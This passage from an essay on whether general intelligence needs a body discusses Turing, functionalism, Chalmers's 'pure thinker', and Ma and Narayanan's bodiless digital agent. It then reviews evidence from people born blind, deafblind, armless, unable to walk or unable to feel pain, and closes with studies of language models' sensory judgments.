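Turing had been more enthusiastic about bodies two years earlier. In a 1948 paper, which Brooks discusses in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, he imagined a robot with television cameras, microphones and wheels, controlled from a distance by a huge computer. Turing called this probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but dismissed it as too slow and impractical. He suggested that a machine with little or no body could work on games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He worried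 that learning languages might depend too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible, although language models have since learned to write fluently without a body. Brooks is right that Turing chose the bodiless route for practical reasons. But Turing's confidence in the robot was also only a judgement about what would work, not an argument that intelligence requires a body.

### Why the material might not matter

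Turing's writing about computers in general gives a stronger reason to think that intelligence needs no body. In the 19th century Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, an entirely mechanical computer that could in theory have done the same calculations as an electronic one, only more slowly. Turing concluded that the use of electricity in both brains and modern computers is a superficial similarity, and that anyone looking for important similarities should look for "mathematical analogies of function".

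He gave a simple example of a machine that can be described purely by its function. A wheel clicks round through three positions, one each second, unless a lever holds it still, and a lamp lights in one of the positions.

| Position now | Next position if the lever is off | Next position if the lever is on | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | On |

Nothing in the table depends on the wheel. A few transistors could follow the same table, and so could three people passing a hat around a circle. Turing pointed out that a digital computer with enough speed and memory can imitate any machine that such a table describes.

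In the 1960s Hilary Putnam and other philosophers developed a similar idea into a theory of mind called functionalism. An early version, state functionalism, compared mental states to the positions in a table like this one. On this view, a state counts as thirst because of its role: a lack of water causes it, and it leads the creature to look for a drink. The state can occur in any material that can play this role.

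In 1976, the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system stores symbols, combines them into larger expressions and turns some expressions into others according to rules. They thought that such a system has all it needs for general intelligence, and that anything with general intelligence must be such a system. "Physical" meant only that the system has to exist in some material, not that it needs arms or eyes. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, write that recent language models seem to support the hypothesis. The models support its general idea better than its details, since they compute with vectors rather than symbols.

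However, a mind could run on any material and still need a body. Even Turing's wheel has a lever for input, and the role of thirst includes looking for a drink. A functionalist can therefore believe that every mind needs a loop of sensing and acting, as long as a simulated loop would do just as well. Functionalism conflicts much more directly with the idea that only a living body can support a mind. Searle, who rejected functionalism, used the Chinese Room to argue that a system could have the right organization and still understand nothing.

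### A thinker with no senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, a January 2023 address, Chalmers (2024) asks whether anything could think without ever having been able to sense. He calls such a being a pure thinker. It has no sight, touch or awareness of a body, and it can't form mental images. Chalmers counts any input from outside, any sensory experience and any picture-like representation as sensing, which makes his case harder to prove because a pure thinker must lack all three.

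The idea dates back at least to the 11th century, when the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created fully grown and floating in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they can't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still be sure that he existed. As Chalmers notes, the floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because uncovering his eyes would let him see. A better example is an AI system with no inputs or outputs that thinks only about arithmetic. It might judge that one plus one is two, and then prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

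Chalmers argues that a system that thinks without senses is possible because we can conceive of one, and we should treat what we can conceive of as possible unless we find a reason not to. One reason would be that all thinking has a feature that depends on the senses. We might not know about this feature, just as people once didn't know that water was H₂O. Chalmers considers several theories of what it could be and finds each plausible for some thoughts but not for all. Even Barsalou, who traces abstract human concepts to perception, allows that an AI system might have concepts of another kind. When Chalmers and Clark argued that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, they assumed that some other thinking happens entirely inside the head.

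A pure thinker could not think about everything, though. Chalmers also considers a being that can understand and produce language but has no other senses, which he regards as more like a language model. The table summarizes what he thinks each could do.

| Subject of the thought | Pure thinker | Thinker that also uses language |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, logic, causes and truth | Yes | Yes |
| Itself and its own thinking | Yes | Yes |
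| Barack Obama, or water | Only by description, as whatever has certain characteristics | Yes, because other people's words connect it to them |
| Red, pain or loudness | Only their abstract structure | Partly, by relying on people who have felt or seen them |
| Walking, dancing or riding a bicycle | Some theory, but no full practical grasp | Partly, in the same way |
| Space | As mathematics describes it, but probably not as people perceive it | Probably the same |
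| "That one", said of a thing in view | No | Only about its text input, or a thing that another speaker has picked out |

The missing concepts may not affect performance much. Chalmers uses the example of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves, she learns what red looks like. But if she was already a perfect reasoner, Chalmers doubts that she could now answer any question about colour that she couldn't answer before. He similarly predicts that if text captured everything in a set of training images, a powerful language model trained on that text should do as well on written questions as one trained on the images. This prediction depends on complete descriptions, which people rarely write.

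Chalmers calls his quick arguments far from conclusive, and being able to conceive of something is fairly weak evidence that it is possible. Someone who had never seen the proof that there are infinitely many primes could easily conceive of a largest one. Still, the pure thinker challenges the constitutive claim that a body is part of what thinking is. Defenders of that claim need to explain what is missing when a system without a body proves a theorem.

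The causal claim is easier to defend. Chalmers himself thinks that a human born with no working senses, including bodily ones, would very probably never learn to think. His arithmetical system must also get its abilities from some source, and an engineer who built them in might have learned arithmetic by counting on their fingers. If general intelligence means learning and performing unfamiliar tasks, the pure thinker isn't an example of it either, because it would need at least a way to communicate before anyone could give it a task or find out its answer.

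### Four abilities and a digital agent

Ma and Narayanan give an argument about agents that do have tasks. They define an agent as something that senses and acts in a continuing loop, and embodiment as being present in physical space. By these definitions, an agent that works entirely inside a computer has no body, even if it is a character in a simulated world, which Tan and Jaiswal would call embodied. Ma and Narayanan therefore accept the third step of the ladder, a sensorimotor loop, and argue only against requiring the higher steps.

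They say that anything with four abilities is intelligent: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that an agent can have all four without a body. Three of them require grounding, but they think a digital environment can supply it.

To be motivated, an agent must rank some situations above others. A system that only predicts words has no such ranking, so one has to come from outside, for example from people who rate its answers. Ma and Narayanan don't think the ranking has to come from bodily needs, because they regard survival as just a long and difficult goal. They add that rewards must be grounded in usefulness in the real world. This doesn't fit their own example of a program that learned to play Go extremely well, because its reward was winning, which has no obvious use outside the game.

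Some people think prediction is the only ability that requires no grounding, because a network can learn to predict text from statistical patterns alone. The prediction itself requires no grounding, but the network still depends indirectly on what people have sensed, through the text they wrote.

Ma and Narayanan argue that an agent can understand causes only by acting and observing what changes. The environment must follow consistent rules but needn't be physical. For example, an agent could delete a file and find that a program no longer starts. This seems right, though they may be asking for more than an agent needs. Most people know that smoking causes cancer from reading or hearing about other people's research, without having done an experiment themselves.

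Learning from experience requires a way to tell good results from bad ones and a way to get more of the good ones. Ma and Narayanan point to programs that mastered chess and Go, predicted the shapes of proteins and discovered mathematical algorithms. The protein program, AlphaFold, learned from structures that scientists had already measured in laboratories, rather than by acting in a digital world. Its success shows that a program can make excellent use of data other people gathered from the physical world, but it doesn't show that a program can gain experience of its own.

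If the four abilities are enough for intelligence, and none of them needs a body, then intelligence doesn't need one. But they don't seem to be enough for *general* intelligence. A Go program has a goal, predicts how a game will develop, works out the effects of its moves and improves with practice, but it can only play Go. Ma and Narayanan took their four abilities from five published definitions, one of which measures success "in a wide range of environments". Their list leaves out this breadth, which many people think depends on a body.

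Ma and Narayanan define intelligence as mastery of the agent's own environment, so an agent that works online doesn't need physical skills such as knowing how hard to grip an egg. This is reasonable if general intelligence means the ability to do any job on a computer, as in Ng's test, but it rules out the coffee test in advance. They also classify feelings, consciousness and the ability to set one's own goals as human traits that intelligence doesn't require. An enactivist would say that this classification assumes what they need to prove.

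### The cooperative human

As an example of such an agent, Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model on a server that can browse the internet, keep notes in files and write its own software tools. A cooperative human gives it a goal, such as making a certain amount of money by a deadline. The agent looks for ways to sell its work, perhaps by fixing code or charging for access to data tools. It compares what each method earns and does more of whatever pays best. When it needs a bank transfer or has to get past a website that blocks bots, it asks the human. The human may follow instructions and answer questions, but all the ideas must come from the agent.

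The human might be acting as the agent's body here. If the agent told the human to collect a parcel, for instance, the human would have to find the door, recognize the parcel and carry it without dropping it. None of this would be in the instructions. The agent would be relying on the human's eyes and hands, and on a lifetime of practice in using them.

But the objection doesn't apply equally to every kind of help. Transferring money takes a bank account and legal permission but hardly requires a body, and a bank could let software do it. People also depend on one another without being less intelligent for it, as a company director relies on staff to move parcels. The objection is stronger the more thinking the human has to do to make the agent's instructions work. When a person followed Claude's instructions for making coffee, mistakes in those instructions still spoiled the attempt, which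 suggests that a cooperative human doesn't automatically make up for an agent's lack of understanding.

Ma and Narayanan say that their agent could match the human at arbitrarily complex tasks "if implemented optimally". This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the dispute is over whether anyone could implement it that well without giving it a body. They concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodiment, because a consistent simulated environment is so hard to create. They even think physical intuition might be practical to learn only through bodily experience.

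The concession leaves their main claim intact, since something can be possible without being the easiest route, but it makes their argument little help in deciding what to build. It is also odd given their own example, an agent that learns on the internet. The internet already exists, so nobody would have to create an environment for the agent. If Chen and colleagues are right that today's language models are already generally intelligent, the concession was unnecessary.

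### Whether a computer is already a body

Some people object that no AI system is bodiless, because every program runs on a machine that takes up space. Ma and Narayanan reply that the machine isn't part of the agent. A universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that Turing described in 1936, can carry out any calculation that another computer can. So engineers can move a program to different hardware and get the same results.

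This reply leaves out speed. When Turing explained in 1950 that one digital computer could do the work of any other, he set speed aside. But speed matters to an agent in a changing environment, because a program that takes an hour to decide to brake can't replace one that takes a tenth of a second. The reply also doesn't cover mortal computation, which ties learned knowledge to one piece of hardware.

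The same reasoning also fails for robots. Engineers can replace a robot's processor with a different one that runs the same program, but the robot still has a body, so being able to change the hardware shows only that the processor isn't the body. Ma and Narayanan could answer more simply that a server isn't a body in the relevant sense because the agent doesn't use it to explore and change its surroundings, as an animal uses its limbs. The server still needs electricity and repairs, so the objection is relevant to upkeep even if it tells us little about what intelligence requires.

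### A virtual body as a compromise

Some researchers think that intelligence needs a body but that a virtual one is enough. Ma and Narayanan attribute this view to LeCun and to Yonatan Bisk and colleagues. LeCun proposed in 2022 that agents could learn how the world works in physics simulations. Bisk and colleagues argued in *Experience Grounds Language* (2020) that understanding language takes several senses and a body, which can be virtual.

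This view differs from a complete rejection of embodiment, although in both cases the agent could consist entirely of software. An agent with a virtual body has a location, so it sees one side of a box and has to move to see the other, and walls stop it. An agent that edits files and sends requests to websites also acts and gets feedback, but it has no limbs and no point of view in space. Ma and Narayanan think this kind of interaction is enough, whereas Bisk and colleagues want something more like a body. Chalmers thinks that some thought requires no interaction at all.

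Goertzel (2004), in *Post-Embodied AI*, took a position between these. He thought a body was useful for AGI but not strictly necessary, though trying to build AGI without one would be foolish. One of his reasons was that common sense is hard to write down. Cyc, a large database of everyday facts in a logical language, listed 14 meanings of the word "in", and Goertzel thought none of them quite captured it. Similarly, if Ben gives Izabela a ball, he no longer has it, but if he gives her a cold, he may still have it. A programmer can add a rule about solid objects, but that rule will need exceptions too, much as in Dreyfus's regress. A system that has seen many people hand things over can draw on those examples instead.

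Goertzel also expected a body to teach skills that are useful elsewhere. Controlling a body while pursuing both immediate and distant goals would be good practice for planning, and modeling one's own body would be good practice for understanding one's own mind. He wanted a "post-embodied" system, which would have one or more bodies but also learn from conversation and from databases that people had prepared. He found the simulated worlds of 2004 too simple and wanted to supplement them with perception of the real world.

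Language models have weakened part of this case. Goertzel saw a vicious circle in learning common sense from ordinary text, because a system would need common sense to understand the text in the first place. By training to predict words, language models learned a good deal of common sense and of how to understand text together. Goertzel also expected teaching by conversation alone to be painfully slow, but he was thinking of a system that talked to people one conversation at a time, not one trained on trillions of words. His claim that bodily practice improves planning and self-knowledge is separate, and researchers can test it by training agents in simulated worlds.

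### What a digital world leaves out

The best reply from supporters of a physical body builds on Brooks's complaint that simulations leave out real difficulties. If the programmers of a simulated kitchen forget to make wet floors slippery, the agent will never slip and can't discover the mistake by exploring. People also design much of the feedback in a digital world, such as a point for getting an egg into the pan. A real egg can crack in the hand, roll off the counter or turn out to be rotten even if nobody planned for it.

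Ma and Narayanan answer a related worry, that digital environments contain too little detail, by calling it a practical limit and not a theoretical one. They cite the sampling theorem, according to which a series of separate measurements can capture a continuous signal perfectly if the measurements are frequent enough:

sampling rate > 2 × highest frequency in the signal

People can hear frequencies up to about 20,000 cycles per second, so a recording needs a little over 40,000 measurements per second. A compact disc uses 44,100. The sampling theorem shows that digital storage is no obstacle to representing the sound of a hammer hitting a nail, but it applies only to a signal that someone has measured. A recording can't show what would have happened if the carpenter had swung harder, and a simulation can show it only if the programmers got the physics right.

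A better reply is that not every digital world is a simplified copy of the physical one. Nobody designed the internet as a whole. Sellers lie, prices change and websites stop working, so an agent that tries to make money there will get plenty of feedback that no programmer planned. For work that people do online, the internet is the real environment. Etzioni made a similar point about operating systems in his reply to Brooks.

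The complaint about simplified worlds is most serious when an agent needs to know something new about the physical world. An online agent might suggest a promising chemical reaction, but testing it requires mixing the chemicals. An automated laboratory could do that and send back the measurements. The agent would then be sensing and acting in the physical world, and one could call the laboratory its body, although it would have little in common with an animal's body.

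## What people with limited senses or movement show

People born blind, without arms or unable to feel pain help show how much ordinary bodily experience human intelligence needs, which no one could ethically test by depriving a child of senses or movement. For example, one clear case of a generally intelligent person who has been blind from birth is enough to show that general intelligence doesn't require sight. People who lose an ability as adults provide weaker evidence, because their intelligence may have depended on that ability while they were growing up.

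### What people born blind know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow but might suppose that yellow was a texture. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Each person sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in print or Braille, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

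The table shows how closely the two groups' piles matched, where 1 is perfect agreement. It also gives a score for how easy it was for sighted people to describe their piles, which is higher when different people use the same few words.

| Feature | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

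Blind participants did worst on colour, the easiest feature to put into words, which suggests that they weren't mainly remembering what others had told them. Kim and colleagues think that blind people instead work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is, and the mistakes support this. Participants were asked whether a parrot, an ostrich or a giraffe has the most unusual shape. Among sighted participants, 65% chose the parrot, but 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. The same reasoning led most blind participants to say, correctly, that sharks have scales. Most sighted participants said skin, because the scales are too fine to see easily.

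Locke's writings suggest another explanation. Blind people have felt round things and long things, so a description of a shape reminds them of something, whereas a colour word doesn't. Kim and colleagues could not fully rule this out. So the results for shape don't show that language is enough, since touch may have given the words their meaning.

Colour is a better test, because only sight can detect it. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, studied both what people know about colour and how they reason about it. According to Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, only half of the 20 participants born blind gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, compared with practically all of the 19 sighted participants. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match in colour,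 and thought two books less likely to match. They also made similar predictions about invented objects from an imaginary island, such as green gems that the islanders use for power, so they could not have been relying on remembered colours. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny concludes that conversation conveys an understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts about it.

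In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both groups gave fairy-tale books more colours than instruction manuals. A blind participant explained that colours attract children's attention, while a sighted one recalled the books at home. The blind participants' estimates followed those of a sighted reference group fairly closely, with an average correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. A text-only version of GPT-4 gave similar estimates.

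Blind people who know the facts about colour still differ from sighted people in some ways. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age share the intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people. Brain scans suggest that the two groups also store knowledge of colour differently. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that when people compared colour words, activity in a visual area of the brain reflected how similar the colours were in sighted people, while activity in an area involved in language did so in blind people.

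A person born blind may well lack the experience of red, like the imaginary scientist Mary in her black-and-white room, and has to rely on others to learn the colour of a new car. But these are gaps in particular knowledge. The blind participants in the animal study may not be typical, because the researchers recruited them at a convention and they averaged 15.5 years of education. That would matter for estimating an average, but they are still counterexamples to any claim that general intelligence needs sight.

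### Deafblind people and the work done by touch

Helen Keller, whom Turing cited as proof that education doesn't require eyes or ears, could see and hear until an illness at 19 months. In *The Story of My Life* (1903), she recalled that she went on making a sound for "water" afterwards. She also invented gestures, such as pretending to slice and butter bread when she wanted some. When Keller was six, her teacher, Anne Sullivan, arrived and began spelling words into her palm with finger movements. Keller copied the movements without knowing that they were words. About a month later, Sullivan held one of Keller's hands under a pump and spelled "water" into the other, and Keller understood that the movements named what she was feeling. She later took a degree at Radcliffe College and wrote several books.

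Keller learned language through touch, which also gave her experience of the things her first words referred to, such as water, bread and dolls. In Harnad's terms, she could ground a core vocabulary by touch and learn the rest from definitions and descriptions. Her situation was therefore very different from that of a system that has only text. She also had an active body in the years before Sullivan arrived, but by her own later account, language transformed her thinking. Memories of life before language are unreliable, but her case suggests that a body with a working sensorimotor loop did not develop her thinking very far without a way to learn from other people.

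Marie Heurtin, born deaf and blind in France in 1885, learned Braille and school subjects such as history without the 19 months of sight and hearing that might explain Keller's success. She started learning at the age of ten, when a nun took away her favourite pocket knife and returned it once she copied a sign for it. Laura Bridgman, whom Samuel Gridley Howe taught in Boston half a century before Keller, is a weaker counterexample because she could see and hear until she fell ill at two, though she also lost most of her sense of smell and taste. Howe stuck labels with raised letters on spoons, keys and other objects, and she learned to match the labels to the objects before she learned to spell.

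These accounts come largely from the pupils and their teachers, not from controlled tests, and devoted individual teaching made an enormous difference. Still, they describe children who learned to read and study history with neither sight nor hearing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that understanding requires the amount of visual data in LeCun's calculation.

### Recognizing movements one has never made

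According to motor simulation theories, people understand what someone else is doing by unconsciously imitating it. The observer's brain translates the movement into the commands it would use to make it, and recognizes the action from those commands. If so, people born without arms should have trouble understanding what others do with theirs. Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested this in eight experiments in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016). Despite some variation, people born with missing or severely shortened arms could recognize, predict and remember arm movements as efficiently as other people.

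People tend to see a moving arm as slightly further along its path than it really is, but only if the next position would be comfortable for a real arm. Researchers had treated this bias as a sign of simulation, yet the participants without typical arms showed it too. They had apparently learned how an elbow can move without having a typical one.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza later changed their minds about part of this after testing more people. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), they compared eight people born without typical arms, including the five from the earlier study, with 27 others. In one experiment, participants watched longer and longer clips of an actress miming actions, such as playing the guitar, until they recognized each action. Those without typical arms needed to see no more of the video than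 the others.

The result was different when the video showed only 12 moving dots marking an actor's head and main joints. The table gives the median number of actions, out of 20, that people recognized. It leaves out one participant born without typical legs as well as arms.

| Group | Arm actions | Other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people born without typical arms | 10 | 18 |
| 27 people with typical limbs | 14 | 17 |

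The participant without typical arms or legs did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. Everyone recognized nearly all of the same arm actions when an actor mimed them in an ordinary video, so the actions were familiar. Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that when a display is hard to interpret, silently imitating a movement keeps it in memory long enough to identify it. If so, experience of moving would help people recognize actions only when the display is hard to interpret.

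Some of the participants had more experience of using their hands than the phrase "born without arms" suggests. One had fully working hands attached just below the shoulders, and three others had at least a couple of fingers. The other four had no hands, which is a small number to draw conclusions from. In *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) found that people born with one hand made more errors than amputees or two-handed people when judging whether a pictured hand was a left or a right one. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people born with facial paralysis recognize expressions efficiently, but notes that they may have developed unusually good visual skills to compensate. Compensation would weaken the case against motor simulation in everyone else, but it would not support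 the claim that people *need* to have made a movement to recognize it.

### Children who have never walked

Spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, allows a broader test of intelligence than recognizing a mimed guitar. Children with type 1 never sit without support, those with type 2 can sit but not walk unaided, and those with type 3 usually walk for at least part of their lives.

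The review *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* describes a study that von Gontard and colleagues published in 2002. They gave intelligence tests to 96 patients with the disease, aged 6 to 18, and compared them with 45 healthy siblings and 59 other healthy children. The patients had normal intelligence, with no differences between the three types of the disease, and the adolescent patients scored higher than the comparison group. The researchers thought the adolescents had developed intellectual strategies to make up for what they couldn't do physically.

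Only 18 of the 96 had type 1, and some of those were on the borderline with type 2. Of the 261 patients in the original sample, 128 had died, most of them with type 1. The study therefore provides better evidence about children who can sit up and use their hands to some extent than about those who can hardly move.

A later review, *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy*, also finds that overall intelligence is generally normal, especially in types 2 and 3. Verbal comprehension is normal or nearly normal, but working memory and processing speed are lower in some patients, particularly those with type 2. Physical impairment may partly explain the lower speed scores, because the tests usually require people to mark answers with a pencil, and in one study patients with greater impairment had lower scores. It explains the lower memory scores less well, because the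 usual memory tests involve repeating numbers aloud.

The evidence for type 1 is less clear. Many developmental scales count physical skills in the total, so a child who can't roll over scores low however much they understand. Yet *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* describes two children who had cognitive problems, contrary to the common impression that children with the disease are especially bright. Lack of movement could be the cause, but the genetic fault could also affect the brain directly, or breathing difficulties could deprive it of oxygen. The disease provides good evidence that children can develop normal reasoning and language without walking, but much weaker evidence about children with almost no movement.

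### Decisions without feedback from the body

Damasio's belief that intelligence depends on feelings rests partly on his earlier work on decisions. His somatic marker hypothesis holds that after people are hurt or rewarded in a situation, their bodies react when a similar one comes up, perhaps with a faster heartbeat or sweaty palms. Feeling that reaction steers them towards a good choice, often before they can explain it.

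The main evidence comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, which *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* describes. A player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards from four decks. In two of the decks, each card pays $100, but occasional penalties total $1,250 over ten cards, for a net loss of $250. In the other two, each card pays $50 and penalties total $250 over ten cards, for a net gain of $250. Healthy players usually learn to prefer the decks with the smaller payments.

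People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, often keep choosing the losing decks. Their intelligence and memory are normal, but they make poor decisions in daily life too. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* explains that they sweat after a win or a loss, as other people do, but don't sweat before reaching for a bad deck. This fits Damasio's hypothesis. But the damage might impair their ability to foresee a loss, in which case the missing sweat would be a result of the problem and not its cause.

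A better test comes from patients whose brains are intact but whose bodies send back less information. North and O'Carroll gave the gambling task to people with spinal cord injuries in 2001. In 2004, Heims and colleagues gave it to people with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that regulate heartbeat, blood pressure and sweating. Neither group did worse than healthy people. The spinal patients still had some feedback, because the vagus nerve runs from the internal organs to the brain without passing through the spinal cord. People with autonomic failure have lost much of the bodily reaction itself, so their results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis.

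Damasio's reply is what he calls the "as-if body loop". Once the brain has learned to associate a situation with a bodily state, it can imitate that state without involving the body, and according to *Unconscious knowledge* it does so more often than not. The patients had decades of normal feedback before their illness or accident, so their brains could have learned these associations then. This explanation preserves the hypothesis, but it also means accepting that an adult can make good decisions without the bodily reaction. If a brain can imitate the reaction, a computer might be able to too.

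*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* criticizes the hypothesis more generally. The bodily reaction comes after the brain has evaluated a reward or a threat, so it is unclear why the brain would need feedback from the body before acting on that evaluation. Neither this criticism nor the evidence from the patients settles whether a child whose body had never reacted this way could learn to make good decisions.

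### Growing up without pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain lack a signal that Man and Damasio want to build into robots. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain: Novel SCN9A Missense and In-Frame Deletion Mutations* describes a British girl who bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress. When she broke a bone in her foot at four, doctors took weeks to discover it, partly because she didn't complain. By five she had stopped biting her fingers because adults had taught her and reasoned with her. Her cognitive development was normal. *Neglected painless wounds in a child with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Akhaddar and Malih, 2014) describes a 13-year-old Moroccan boy who had lost a toe and part of a finger, but whose cognitive development was also normal.

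*A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* notes that some forms of the condition involve intellectual disability. One gene responsible, *NTRK1*, carries the instructions for a receptor that helps nerve cells grow, so a fault in it could affect the brain as well as the sense of pain. Children with the condition who develop normally are therefore more informative about whether intelligence needs pain, although the evidence about them comes from individual case reports.

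Injuries shorten the lives of many children with congenital insensitivity to pain, though Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat and colleagues (2024), in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain: A Case Study of a Rare Genetic Disorder*, say that careful medical attention can extend them. Pain seems to matter much more for keeping a body intact than for learning to reason, and other people can provide some of the protection it gives. This counts against treating pain as necessary for a mind. It doesn't refute the broader claim that a mind needs something at stake, because a child who feels no pain can still be hungry, upset or lonely, and can still die. It also suggests that a robot without any way to detect damage would need frequent inspections.

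### Kittens in a carousel and babies on the move

The best-known evidence that movement matters is a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. They raised kittens in the dark, then put them in a lit carousel in pairs for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and a mechanism moved its partner in the same way, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards, the kittens that had walked avoided an apparent drop under one side of a sheet of glass, but the passengers did not distinguish that side from the shallow one. As *Rediscovering Richard Held* explains, Held and Hein concluded that animals have to move themselves to develop visual skills, and supporters of sensorimotor theories still cite the result.

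However, *Where Is the Action in Perception?* raises the possibility that the carried kittens saw the drop perfectly well but had not learned to connect what they saw with how to move their legs. A kitten that has never walked in the light has had little chance to learn this. The experiment is strong evidence that moving helps an animal learn to guide its movements by sight. It doesn't show that a passive observer can't learn what a cliff looks like, and it didn't test reasoning.

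Human infants offer evidence of wider effects. When babies begin to crawl, they have to watch where they are going and keep their balance at the same time. Anderson, He and colleagues (2019), in *Do Balance Demands Induce Shifts in Visual Proprioception in Crawling Infants?*, describe how babies start to use motion at the edges of their vision to control their posture, which leaves the centre free for watching the route. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* argues that crawling has such broad effects because it gives infants new goals and problems at once.

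Babies who crawl are often more mature in other ways, so comparing them with babies who don't yet crawl can be misleading. Training studies partly avoid this problem. In *Stimulating the motor development of very premature infants*, babies spent eight weeks practising crawling on a small skateboard. They learned to crawl sooner and scored higher on a general development questionnaire, including on communication. Parents normally fill in this questionnaire, so their hopes for the training may have influenced the scores.

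Some of the benefit may come from how other people respond. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* describes a study of 50 infants at 11 and 13 months, in which those who could walk were more likely to fetch distant objects and carry them to their mothers. A mother who receives a toy has a reason to talk about it. If that is how walking helps with language, bringing toys to a child who can't walk could help in the same way. This would fit the normal verbal comprehension of many children with spinal muscular atrophy.

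Even early reaching may change what infants understand. Three-month-olds can't yet grasp things, so experimenters gave them Velcro mittens that stuck to toys. According to *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, infants who had used the mittens expected an adult to keep reaching for the same toy after it moved, while infants who had only watched someone else use them did not. Other claims about the mittens have held up less well. In *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022) assigned 96 Swedish infants to two weeks of practice with the mittens, two weeks of watching, or no training, and found that practice did not improve their reaching. This result weakens the case for the mittens but does not directly contradict the earlier finding, because the study measured reaching rather than how infants interpret other people's actions.

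These experiments support the claim that moving helps minds develop. They show that children can gain certain skills earlier or perform them better by moving, but a child might still reach the same point later or by another route without it.

### What none of these people lacked

Everyone in these studies had a living body and at least one sense that worked well. Keller had touch, people born without arms could watch others use theirs, and children with severe muscular atrophy could see and hear. They also had carers who fed them, talked to them and often did for them what their own bodies could not. The cases therefore suggest that general intelligence doesn't depend on any one sense or on normal movement. They don't show whether a mind needs a body at all, and they are consistent with Chalmers's expectation that a human born with no working senses would never learn to think.

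Their brains also evolved in ancestors who could see, hear and walk. They may therefore have inherited some of what they could not learn from experience, such as a readiness to pick out objects or to treat moving limbs as belonging to someone with a purpose.

The brain doesn't seem to inherit a finished plan of the body, though. In people born without arms, the brain areas that would normally control the arms serve neighbouring body parts instead, according to research that Vannuscorps and Caramazza cite. So evolution probably contributes something more general than built-in knowledge of how arms work, but no study of people can remove that contribution to see what would be left. An AI model didn't evolve, so anything that evolution gave these people would have to come from its designers or its training data.

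## What AI models have learned without a body

Language models have no evolutionary ancestors or childhood, and some earlier ones learned only from text. Studying them can therefore show how much a system can learn without a body of its own, although people with bodies wrote nearly all the text these models learn from.

### Colour, pitch and place

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) gave GPT models pairs of colours, written as six-character computer codes, and pairs of musical tones, written as frequencies, and asked how similar the two colours or tones were. They asked similar questions about loudness, consonants, tastes and timbre, the quality that makes a violin sound different from a flute. The table shows the correlation between the models' answers and people's, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

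| Judgement | Model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because the ratings from one half of Marjieh and colleagues' human raters correlated at only 0.63 with those from the other half. The models also rated notes an octave apart as especially alike, as people do. The models could not have memorized people's pitch ratings, because Marjieh and colleagues collected them for the study. But GPT-4 often explained its ratings by mentioning octaves and frequency ratios, so it may have been applying music theory it had read.

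GPT-4 can also take images as input, which allowed a test of whether seeing the colours helped. Its answers had a correlation of 0.84 with people's when it worked from the codes, 0.79 from colour names and 0.77 from pictures of the colours. It also picked up differences between languages. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and GPT-4 divided the blues roughly that way when it answered in Russian. But it overused turquoise, choosing that name for 46 of 330 colour samples, compared with 15 for people.

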